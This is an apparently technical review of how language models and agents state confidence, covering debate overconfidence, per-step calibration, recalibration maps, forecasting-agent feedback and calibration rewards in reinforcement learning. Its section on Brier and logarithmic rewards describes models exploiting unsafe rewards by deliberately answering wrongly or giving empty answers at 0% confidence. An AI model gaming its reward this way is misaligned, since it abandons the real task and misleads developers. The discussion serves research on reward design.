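In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that calibration error fell over rounds as they repeatedly told Zephyr-7B to avoid stereotypes or toxic language. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, expected calibration error fell and then settled within one or two rounds. For the rewriting of toxic text, they measured whether the model's less uncertain outputs were also its better ones, and the error on this measure settled from the sixth round.

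| | Self-improvement on MMLU | Moral self-correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Exam questions | Questions about social bias; rewriting toxic text |
| Models | Llama-2-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Zephyr-7B |
| What guides the revision | The model's own feedback | A moral instruction in every round |
| Source of confidence | Token probabilities | Probabilities of the answer options; variation in meaning between generated texts |
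| Success with plain prompting | Fell for Llama; dipped, then rose for the DeepSeek model | Rose, then levelled off |
| Calibration error | Rose | Fell, then levelled off |

The instructions are a more likely cause of the difference on multiple-choice questions than the choice of measure, which can't explain it because both studies computed ECE from token probabilities. In many of the bias questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer and the right choice is to say so, so an instruction to avoid stereotypes favours the right choice. By contrast, feedback that a model writes on its own chemistry answer adds no information that the model didn't already have.

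Zephyr's uncertainty kept falling over the rounds, which helped its calibration because its answers had improved too. Llama's answers got worse, so it would have become more overconfident even if its confidence had stayed the same. The DeepSeek model fits this account less well, since its calibration didn't improve even when its accuracy did. Nobody has run both tasks on the same model, so differences between the models may also matter. Liu and colleagues left out reasoning tasks, because researchers disagree about whether self-correction works on them, so their result doesn't contradict the one on MMLU.

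### Confidence under opposition

Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured stated confidence over several rounds in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, using 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. One side wins each debate, so the bets of calibrated debaters would average 50.

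| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model, told that they are equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Confidence rose in all three settings, although the last increase in the bottom row is not statistically significant. In 37 of the 60 debates between different models, both sides ended at 75% confidence or more. Two calibrated forecasters with different information can both be above 50% in a particular debate, and each debater had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling this result logically impossible. But two calibrated forecasters can't average 83% over all debates, so the averages are sound evidence of overconfidence.

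This method finds overconfidence without outcome labels, which was useful here because the AI judges often disagreed with each other and sometimes with themselves. Without reliable labels, though, nobody can tell whether the eventual winners were more confident than the losers. Asking for a bet in dollars may also have inflated the numbers, because someone with a 60% chance of winning might reasonably bet everything. This probably wasn't the main cause, since when the models' private notes on debates between different models included a probability, it conflicted with the bet only 9.4% of the time.

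When a prompt asked each model to consider why its opponent might win, the models' confidence rose less, from 67.0% to 70.1%. It began 17 points too high even so. Confidence still rose by 6.7 points after telling models that they faced a highly skilled debater, when they actually faced a copy of themselves.

### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated trajectory

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated at every step and still give a poor forecast for the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and the agent's 95% confidence in each is calibrated. If failures are independent, all ten steps succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the steps always fail together, the task succeeds 95% of the time. If at most one step fails in any run, the ten 5% failure rates add up and the task succeeds 50% of the time. The step confidences are the same in all three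 cases, so the task's chance of success can't be calculated from them alone.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With both rates at 95%, the chance is 90.25% if ρ is 0 and 95% if ρ is 1. For longer tasks, multiplication gives the right answer if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded.

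An agent's steps are unlikely to be independent, because later steps build on earlier ones. The agent may treat an earlier guess as a fact, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *LProp*. Lin and colleagues measured the effect in 512 runs of Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. They counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the remaining route to the goal, as calculated by a planning program. If the steps were independent, the agent would get through the first 20 without an incorrect step 49% of the time, but it did so 62% of the time. Over 50 steps, the figures are 14% and 27%.

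Multiplying a model's stated confidences can greatly overestimate its chance of getting every step right, even when multiplying its true success rates would underestimate it. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B sets of four unrelated mathematics problems in one conversation. The product of its stated confidences predicted that it would solve all four 84% of the time, but it did so 42% of the time. The product of its actual success rates was 37%. Overconfidence on single problems therefore raised the forecast by 47 points, while ignoring the dependence between problems lowered it by only 5.

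The product also assumes that an agent can't recover from a failed step. In the ALFWorld experiment, Qwen3.5-9B made an error in 201 runs, and its average confidence in the first wrong action was 86%. In 60% of these runs, it later got back to where it had been, measured by distance from the goal. But it completed the task in only 10% of them. Lin and colleagues blame the steps the agent used to undo its mistakes, since each run was limited to 50 steps. Harder games may also explain some of this, because they lead to more errors and fewer successes.

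### Checkpoints in real runs

Asking the agent about the whole task avoids multiplying its confidences for individual steps. Lin and colleagues asked at every step how confident the agent was that it would succeed at the task, and compared each stated confidence with the final outcome. They call the ECE over all these confidences the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. Their first test used Qwen2.5-32B on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. The agent had at most six steps to look up articles and answer.

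| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean stated confidence | Runs that succeeded | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 |

The agent was underconfident at first and very overconfident later. These errors nearly cancel in the average over all 954 answers, where its stated confidence was 64% and its success rate was 63%. The pooled checkpoint error, 0.125, also doesn't show the change in direction. Recalibrating all steps with a single rule reduced the pooled error to 0.028 but left the agent 26 to 41 points overconfident from step 4 onwards.

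The agent's mean confidence fell from 84% at step 3 to 45% at step 6, but the success rate of the runs still going fell faster. Most runs had ended by the late steps, and 77% of those that took exactly three steps had succeeded. Runs still searching at step 5 were less likely to succeed, and the agent didn't lower its confidence enough to match.

Lin and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions and with two smaller models on ALFWorld. They also compared each agent's confidence with a baseline that used only the step number. In the table, "early" and "late" mean steps 1–2 and 4–6 on HotpotQA, and steps 1–10 and 41–50 on ALFWorld.

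| Agent and task | Early overconfidence | Late overconfidence | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of step number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 points | +29 points | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 points | +61 points | above 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 points | +42 points | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 points | +83 points | 0.293 | 0.768 |

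Late overconfidence appeared in all four experiments, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 answers. Gemini got more questions right than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its pooled calibration error was twice as large.

Stated confidence did not consistently rank runs better than the step number did. It did better for Gemini, whose runs were short and similar in length, but much worse for both models on ALFWorld, where failing runs tend to continue until the step limit. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to be conclusive. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports a similar comparison for a Qwen2.5-7B agent in three simulated environments. Step number and output length together predicted success with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86, compared with 0.46 to 0.58 for the untrained agent's stated confidence.

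When Lin and colleagues added each HotpotQA run's final length to their step-number baseline, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645, but a live monitor couldn't use that length because it isn't available until the run ends.

On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B also stated its confidence in each step. It underestimated its chance of taking a correct step by 23 points early on and 31 points late, whereas its late forecasts of success on the whole task were 42 points too high.

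### At the end of a run

Stated confidence can become much more accurate once the agent has an answer. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches, and had them state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the last step, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE from 0.46 to 0.34. Mean AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway, still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps, and 0.85 at the end.

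These results are compatible with the growing overconfidence at later checkpoints. A late checkpoint includes only the runs that are still unfinished, which are often going badly. The last step includes every run, whether it took 11 steps or 80, once the agent has settled on an answer.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador and had taught a future Nobel laureate. It stated 70% and 65% confidence during two unsuccessful searches, then changed its search terms twice before it found the right man. Its early confidence ratings were for approaches it later abandoned. The researchers detected changes of direction in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, one of the question sets, with an average of 8.5 per run.

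The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the agent's last change of direction, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 over the next five. But steps after the last change are also closer to the end, so the agent may have gathered more evidence by then. A comparison with command-line tasks gives some support to the idea that changes of direction make confidence less informative. Agents changed direction less often on those tasks, and GLM-4.7's AUROC partway through was 0.66 to 0.72, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 on the research questions.

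*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes summarizing a run's step confidences by the last, the average or the lowest. Li and colleagues tested these and three other summaries, and none beat the last step's confidence at the end of a run. Waiting until the end may not help in every kind of work, since Kaddour and colleagues found no better ranking when agents reviewed finished code.

On research tasks, a confidence threshold produced fewer false alarms at the last step than halfway through, but it missed more failures. Halfway through, flagging every run with confidence below 90% caught 96% of failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, barely more than the 62% failure rate for all runs. At the last step, the same rule caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs failed.

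Li and colleagues then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One made the agent stop and reflect during the run when its confidence fell below 80%. The other let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90% and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. With similar numbers of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models and on all three question sets.

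## Correcting stated confidence from past results

An agent that has been 20 points too confident on its last few hundred tasks will probably be too confident on the next one. A team can correct for this without retraining the model, either by adjusting each confidence estimate after the agent states it or by showing the agent its past results and letting it adjust the estimate itself.

### Fitting a map to the record

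Recalibration starts with past pairs of stated confidence and outcome label, all from the same agent, prompt and kind of task. The team uses these pairs to fit a map, a rule that turns each stated confidence into a corrected one. It then freezes the map and scores both the raw and the corrected numbers on new tasks.

In the earlier log of 100 tasks, the agent succeeded 60% of the time when it stated 90%, and 30% of the time when it stated 60%. The simplest correction subtracts 30 points from every stated confidence. This requires estimating only one number, but it would turn a stated 20% into −10%.

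Platt scaling avoids impossible values by working with log-odds. If x is the stated confidence and q the corrected one, the map is

ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)),

where a moves all the numbers up or down and b spreads them out or pulls them together. For the log, a is −1.13 and b is 0.70. This map turns 90% into 60% and 60% into 30%, and it also covers numbers that the agent has not used yet: 99% becomes 89%, 75% becomes 41% and 20% becomes 11%. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the team has to replace it with something like 99% first.

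Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated confidence should never get a lower corrected one. It starts with the success rate at each stated confidence and combines neighbouring groups when the more confident one has the lower success rate. If an agent succeeds on 8 of 20 tasks where it stated 50% confidence and 6 of 20 where it stated 70%, both values are corrected to the combined success rate of 35%. This method can fit any curve that never falls, but it needs more data than the other two methods.

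A map fitted to little data can make stated confidence less accurate. The 30% in the log comes from 12 successes in 40 tasks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. On new tasks of the same kind, sampling error in the two corrected values adds about 0.0045 to the Brier score on average. That matters little when the correction removes a 30-point bias, which lowers the score by 0.09. But if the agent had been only 5 points too confident, removing the bias would lower the score by just 0.0025, and the map would make it worse overall. A shift would add only about 0.0023, since it estimates one number from all 100 tasks, and would leave the score roughly unchanged. The tasks used for fitting can't reveal this harm, because a table of past success rates always has a calibration error of zero on them.

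The best evidence that recalibration helps in practice comes from forecasting bots, which estimate the probability of real-world events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. It also describes a system whose score on 177 questions improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934, which put it ahead of the human crowd, at 0.0952. But nobody rescaled the crowd's forecasts, and an informal check on different questions did not reproduce the result.

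A cruder correction is to cap forecasts, for example by keeping them between 3% and 97%. A bot that misreads one question and answers with near-certainty can lose more points than it gains from a season of good forecasts. Among prize-winning bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, those that used caps tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48). That figure comes from a survey of bot makers, though, and those who cap their forecasts may also be more careful in other ways.

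### What a map can't correct

A single map can do little to improve the agent's ranking, because it never reverses the order of the stated numbers. Separate maps for different kinds of task can improve it by using the task type, which the team already knows. Suppose an agent states 80% on everything, and succeeds on 90% of documentation changes but only 50% of database changes. With equal numbers of each, a single map gives every task 70%, while two maps give 90% and 50%. However, each separate map is fitted to fewer outcomes. Separate maps would also suit the question-answering agent that was underconfident in its first steps and overconfident in its last ones, since a single map for all steps left the late overconfidence in place.

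A fixed map also goes out of date. Suppose correction cycles improve the agent's work, so that tasks it rates at 90% now succeed 85% of the time instead of 60%. The stated 90% is now only 5 points too high, but the map still lowers it to 60%, which is 25 points too low. A team that runs correction cycles therefore has to keep logging the agent's raw confidence and refit the map after each change to the model, the prompt or the tasks.

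If the team updated the map continuously, it wouldn't have to decide when to refit, but it would have few recent outcomes to work from. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a success rate near one half is 7 percentage points, so the team can't reliably detect a 5-point change. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring how long a system takes to detect a change in conditions, how large its errors are afterwards, and how well it recovers.

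### Leaving the outcomes in view

Language models can also read their past results and draw their own conclusions. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, where models acted as software contractors. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for a short Python task. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the context, along with the running total.

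The tasks came from two pools, 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit. The researchers used all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts, so the true success rate was 50% at every position and earlier results did not help predict whether the next task was solvable. On average, a model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing, and one that accepted only solvable tasks would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

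GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. By the ninth contract, each model had failed on half the tasks it could have accepted, yet its mean stated chance of success was still above 50%.

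The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Their AUROC rose only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's did not rise at all. Being more selective is enough to produce a profit because a model that accepts nearly every contract makes little use of its ability to rank them. Suppose a model gives higher confidence to half the contracts, which succeed 65% of the time, and lower confidence to the rest, which succeed 35% of the time. Accepting all of them earns nothing. Accepting only the first half earns 15 cents per contract offered, with the same ranking as before.

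In many of the larger models, the share of contracts accepted fell much further than stated confidence did. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. They also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and described an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence, which may have contributed to the drop. A stricter threshold partly makes up for inflated confidence when the model makes the decision itself, but it doesn't help a person who decides based on the stated confidence.

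The design doesn't show how much the models learned from the outcomes themselves. After every contract, a message also reminded them to reflect on past successes and failures, and no condition included the reminders without the results. The models also saw outcomes only for contracts they accepted, so they could learn that they had been too bold but not that they had been too cautious. A deployed agent that passes difficult work to people has the same problem, unless the team sometimes lets it attempt tasks it would otherwise hand off.

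### A scored practice game

An agent with no track record can build one on practice questions. In *REHEARSE*, by Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026), a model first plays 50 rounds of a game with questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. It picks one of four answers, states a confidence between 25% and 99%, and receives points under a logarithmic scoring rule. An answer at 90% confidence earns 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99%, it earns 60 or loses 187.

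The whole record then goes into the prompt for each new question. It contains the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the score for every round, along with the running accuracy, the mean confidence and a statement of whether the model is currently overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. The prompt also includes instructions to study this feedback, adjust confidence and think step by step before answering.

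Fang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini on MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), TriviaQA and GSM8K (school mathematics). Average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130. They also tested the game record and the step-by-step instruction separately. The last column below leaves out Llama and Gemma on GSM8K, two of the twelve combinations of model and question set.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE without the two maths results |
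| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 | 0.22 |
| Game record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 | 0.19 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 | 0.18 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 | 0.14 |

Reasoning alone produced four fifths of the improvement in expected calibration error (ECE), and much of that came from better answers. Gemma got only 30% of the mathematics problems right with the plain prompt, which asked for an immediate answer. When it could reason first, it got 95% right, which brought its accuracy closer to its high confidence. Two of the twelve results account for nearly two thirds of the total fall in ECE. With those two excluded, the game record alone helped almost as much as reasoning alone.

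The game record lowered average ECE by 0.03 to 0.04, with or without the reasoning instruction. The record alone also improved ranking for Llama and Gemma, raising AUROC from 0.565 to 0.606 and from 0.558 to 0.651, respectively. For o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B, which are trained to reason before they answer, the record reduced ECE by only 0.01 to 0.02 and lowered AUROC from about 0.72 to 0.69 or slightly less. Current agents resemble these two models more than Llama-3.1-8B, so a team should expect the smaller reduction in ECE.

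The game needs the correct answers to its 50 questions to give feedback, although Fang and colleagues describe the method as needing no labelled calibration data. They left out recalibration methods such as Platt scaling because those need labels. A fair comparison would fit a two-parameter formula such as Platt scaling to the same 50 results and apply it to the same test questions. This would show whether the model gains anything from reading its record that the formula could not provide.

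The number of rounds in the game and the scoring rule seem to matter little. Ten rounds worked about as well as 50 in most comparisons, and with 100 rounds Llama's ECE on MMLU-Pro got worse. In one comparison, Fang and colleagues replaced the logarithmic rule with a symmetric one, which made little difference. The symmetric rule awards c − ¼ points for a right answer at confidence c and deducts the same amount for a wrong one. They mistakenly call it strictly proper, but it rewards exaggeration, as the points rule does.

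Even so, average ECE was only 0.011 worse with the symmetric rule, well within the variation between runs. The models more likely lowered their numbers in response to the running comparison of confidence and accuracy, or just the word "overconfident", than by working out how to maximise their score. A simple check would be to give them only that word as feedback.

### When outcomes keep arriving

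Forecasting agents don't need practice questions, because real events keep providing outcomes to check their forecasts against. They are also accurate enough that their errors are worth studying. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant. These agents state the probability that an event will happen, and the outcome label records whether it did.

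However, live outcomes arrive slowly. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, points out that a team may wait months to learn whether a prompt change helped, and by then the news and the questions will have changed too. The first outcomes to arrive are also unrepresentative. A question such as "Will the central bank cut rates by December?" can settle early only if the answer is yes, so a map fitted to every question settled so far would push forecasts too high. The team can avoid this by fitting the map only to questions whose deadline has passed.

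Agents may also be underconfident, which is less expected. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes cases in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 did the research well and then distrusted its own conclusion. Asked whether New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots, the agent noted that the primary had drawn 1.1 million and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million. But it called the ratio unstable and put the probability at 25%. More than 2 million people voted. In another case, the agent identified a way the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto but gave this an 8% chance, and the Council later adopted one that way.

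These cases came from an audit in which expert forecasters examined 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes the benchmark used, BTF-2, which has 1,417 questions about past events and a frozen collection of documents for research. A list of worst forecasts can't show whether an agent is underconfident overall, because even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, 8% of the events it gives an 8% chance will happen, and those forecasts will be on the list. The audit also includes an error in the other direction. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value, but it lost about 5%.

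An 8% forecast expresses strong confidence that the event won't happen, so it isn't timid in the usual sense. FutureSearch found a gap between the agent's reasoning and its final number. No recalibration map can repair that gap, because raising every 8% forecast would also distort the ones for which 8% was right. A second reader that compares the reasoning with the number might do better.

### Feedback to a fleet of forecasters

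Vyborov and Filatov have run the largest test of continuous feedback described here, using seven agents that make forecasts in fields such as biotechnology, energy and financial markets. Vyborov describes the system in an article accompanying their paper *A Measurably Self-Improving Multi-Agent Forecasting System* (2026). Between February and July 2026 the agents logged 96,161 predictions, of which 73,552 had settled. The system never changes the models' weights. Instead, an eighth agent scores the predictions and writes advice about their calibration, and a ninth turns badly wrong predictions into written lessons, which the forecasters look up before making new predictions.

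The fleet's Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.217 for always stating the base rate on the same questions. Vyborov and Filatov tested whether feedback helped by comparing five agents before and after it began in March. Three improved in both Brier score and "surprise rate", the share of forecasts that missed badly. The biotech agent, told that it was about 11 points underconfident, raised its mean confidence by 7.7 points, and its surprise rate fell from 53.4% to 41.5%. The agents for markets and semiconductors were also told to raise their confidence, but they lowered it and their surprise rates rose.

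Some of the change in surprise rate may come from how a surprise is defined. The system treats a gap of more than 0.40 between forecast and outcome as a surprise, so if the surprise rate uses the same threshold, every forecast between 40% and 60% is a surprise whatever happens. An agent that raises its forecasts from 58% to 66% will have fewer surprises even if it knows nothing new. The Brier scores don't have this problem, but the questions changed over the months, and the lessons and other feedback were in use at the same time as the advice.

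The two agents that moved the wrong way, like GPT-4.1 with its contracts, show that a model can read written feedback and not act on it. A map always takes effect because software applies it. If the team uses both, it has to fit the map to numbers that the agent stated after it received the advice. If the biotech agent raises its numbers by 7.7 points and software then adds the original 11, the result is 7.7 points too high.

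### How much of the error is inconsistency?

Vyborov and Filatov's main claim is that 93.5% to 99.7% of their agents' error is noise and at most 6.5% is bias. Noise here means inconsistency, such as the same forecaster giving different answers to equivalent questions. If they are right, recalibration can fix only a few percent of the error.

Inconsistency can't account for 93.5% of a Brier score of 0.194. If an agent answers the same question many times with the same evidence, its expected Brier score equals the score of its average answer plus the variance of its answers. The variance would therefore have to be 0.181, a standard deviation of 43 points, so the agent would be jumping between about 7% and 93% on a typical question. Averaging its answers would then lower the score to about 0.013, far below the 0.096 reported in the article for superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on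 other questions.

A simpler calculation fits the published figures. Squaring an 11-point bias gives 0.012, or about 6% of 0.194. The published breakdown therefore seems to be the squared bias, with the rest of the Brier score labeled as noise. But the rest also includes uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. Someone who states 50% on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly consistent and calibrated, yet this method would attribute all of their error to noise.

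Some of the remaining error also comes from missing information. *Bias, Information, Noise*, which analyses forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community, treats extracting valid information as a source of accuracy separate from reducing bias and noise. An agent can miss a relevant report even when it works consistently, so a steadier procedure may not help it find the report.

The bias looks much less negligible when compared with the fleet's advantage over the base rate. Correcting an 11-point bias would improve a Brier score by 0.012, about half of that 0.023 advantage. Recalibration produced a similar improvement for the Metaculus bots.

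Inconsistency may still be the larger problem. Vyborov cites separate tests in which the same model answered the same forecasting question with a probability below 20% in some runs and above 80% in others. If an agent's answers to a question vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, inconsistency adds 0.04 to its Brier score, and averaging five independent answers removes four fifths of that. Most winners of the autumn 2025 bot tournament averaged several forecasts, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. To find out how much averaging would help an agent, the team has to ask it the same question several times with the same evidence and log every answer, because one forecast per question doesn't show how much the answers vary, even across thousands of questions.

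## Training agents to state accurate probabilities

Recalibration and written feedback leave a model's weights unchanged. Developers can also train the model to state more accurate probabilities, usually by making its reward depend on them.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Reasoning models usually get 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so a model that states 99% confidence every time gets the same reward as one that gives the same answers with accurate probabilities. The reward also encourages guessing, because an answer with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0.

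### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward for reasoning models that pays for both correctness and calibration. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With outcome label y and stated confidence q, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

| | States 60% | States 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
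| The answer is right | 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 | 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975 |
| The answer is wrong | 0 − 0.6² = −0.36 | 0 − 0.95² = −0.9025 |
| Average if 60% of such answers are right | 0.36 | 0.2375 |

Raising the stated confidence from 60% to 95% improves the score by 0.16 when the answer is right and worsens it by 0.54 when the answer is wrong. The higher number gives a better expected score only if the true chance of being right is above 77.5%.

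A model could also get a perfect Brier score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence, but this reward would give it 0. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

This protection depends on the weight of the Brier term. If the term counts double, the average reward for honest answers becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model would then do better to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the Brier term is safe only up to a weight of 1, and that adding a logarithmic score to the correctness reward is unsafe at any weight. They also found models exploiting unsafe rewards on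 practical datasets.

Damani and colleagues tested a model on an artificial task. It saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or decline by giving an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With a logarithmic term in the reward, the model learned to decline nearly every time, which gave it an ECE of zero and no correct predictions. With the Brier term, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic term didn't cause this failure on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several articles, so the danger depends on the task. But when only calibration was rewarded on HotpotQA, the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence and got nothing right.

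The Brier term penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but a team may prefer errors in one direction. Tan and colleagues describe a safe reward that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated probability. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. In their experiments, models tended to err in the direction that the reward penalised less.

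### What the Brier reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. They compared RLCR with ordinary training for correctness, both alone and with a second model trained to judge the answers. The last two columns show averages over six other question sets, including mathematics and science.

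| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on new tasks | AUROC on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point but made stated confidence better calibrated and more informative. Its Brier score there was 0.21, against 0.235 for always stating the base rate, which gives a skill score of about 0.11. RLCR's advantage over the second model was mostly on new tasks. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the two approaches had the same ECE on mathematics problems (0.10), but the second model ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

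After ordinary training, the ECE on HotpotQA was 37%, equal to the share of wrong answers, and the AUROC was 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same results, and this model stated between 90% and 100% for almost all of its answers.

Ordinary reinforcement learning probably leaves overconfidence largely in place. Damani and colleagues conclude that it makes calibration worse on new tasks, since ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, but they measured confidence differently before and after training, which weakens the comparison. The untrained model usually stated its confidence in its reply, while the trained one had to complete a sentence that the researchers added afterwards. When they prompted the trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on new tasks was 0.39, about the same as before training. In repeats with OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, ordinary training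 changed ECE on new tasks by at most 0.01.

A model trained with RLCR also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from this analysis. On HotpotQA, removing the analysis raised the RLCR model's ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09, and adding it to the ordinary model lowered that model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

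### Numbers the model never tries

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. They attribute this to the model's tendency, before training, to state high confidence. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes only the outputs that the model produces, so it can rarely reward a stated confidence of 30%.

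Suppose the model chooses among a fixed list of confidence values, with probability π for a particular value. Wang and colleagues show that the training signal on that value's raw score is

π × (expected reward for that value − average expected reward).

If the model states 30% confidence in only one of a hundred answers, the training signal for stating 30% is a hundredth of the difference in reward, however much better 30% would be. The model can still lower its expected calibration error (ECE) by moving from one high confidence level to another. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

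Damani and colleagues' Qwen3-8B results partly agree. On HotpotQA, ECE fell only to 0.23 and AUROC reached only 0.58, but on new tasks AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the full range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. The model first answers each question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's label, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average is still 60%. Training then uses equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learns to state confidence from all of these answers, but it learns reasoning only from the correct ones so that it doesn't imitate its own mistakes. Across 16 benchmarks, this first stage improved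 calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

### ConfTuner

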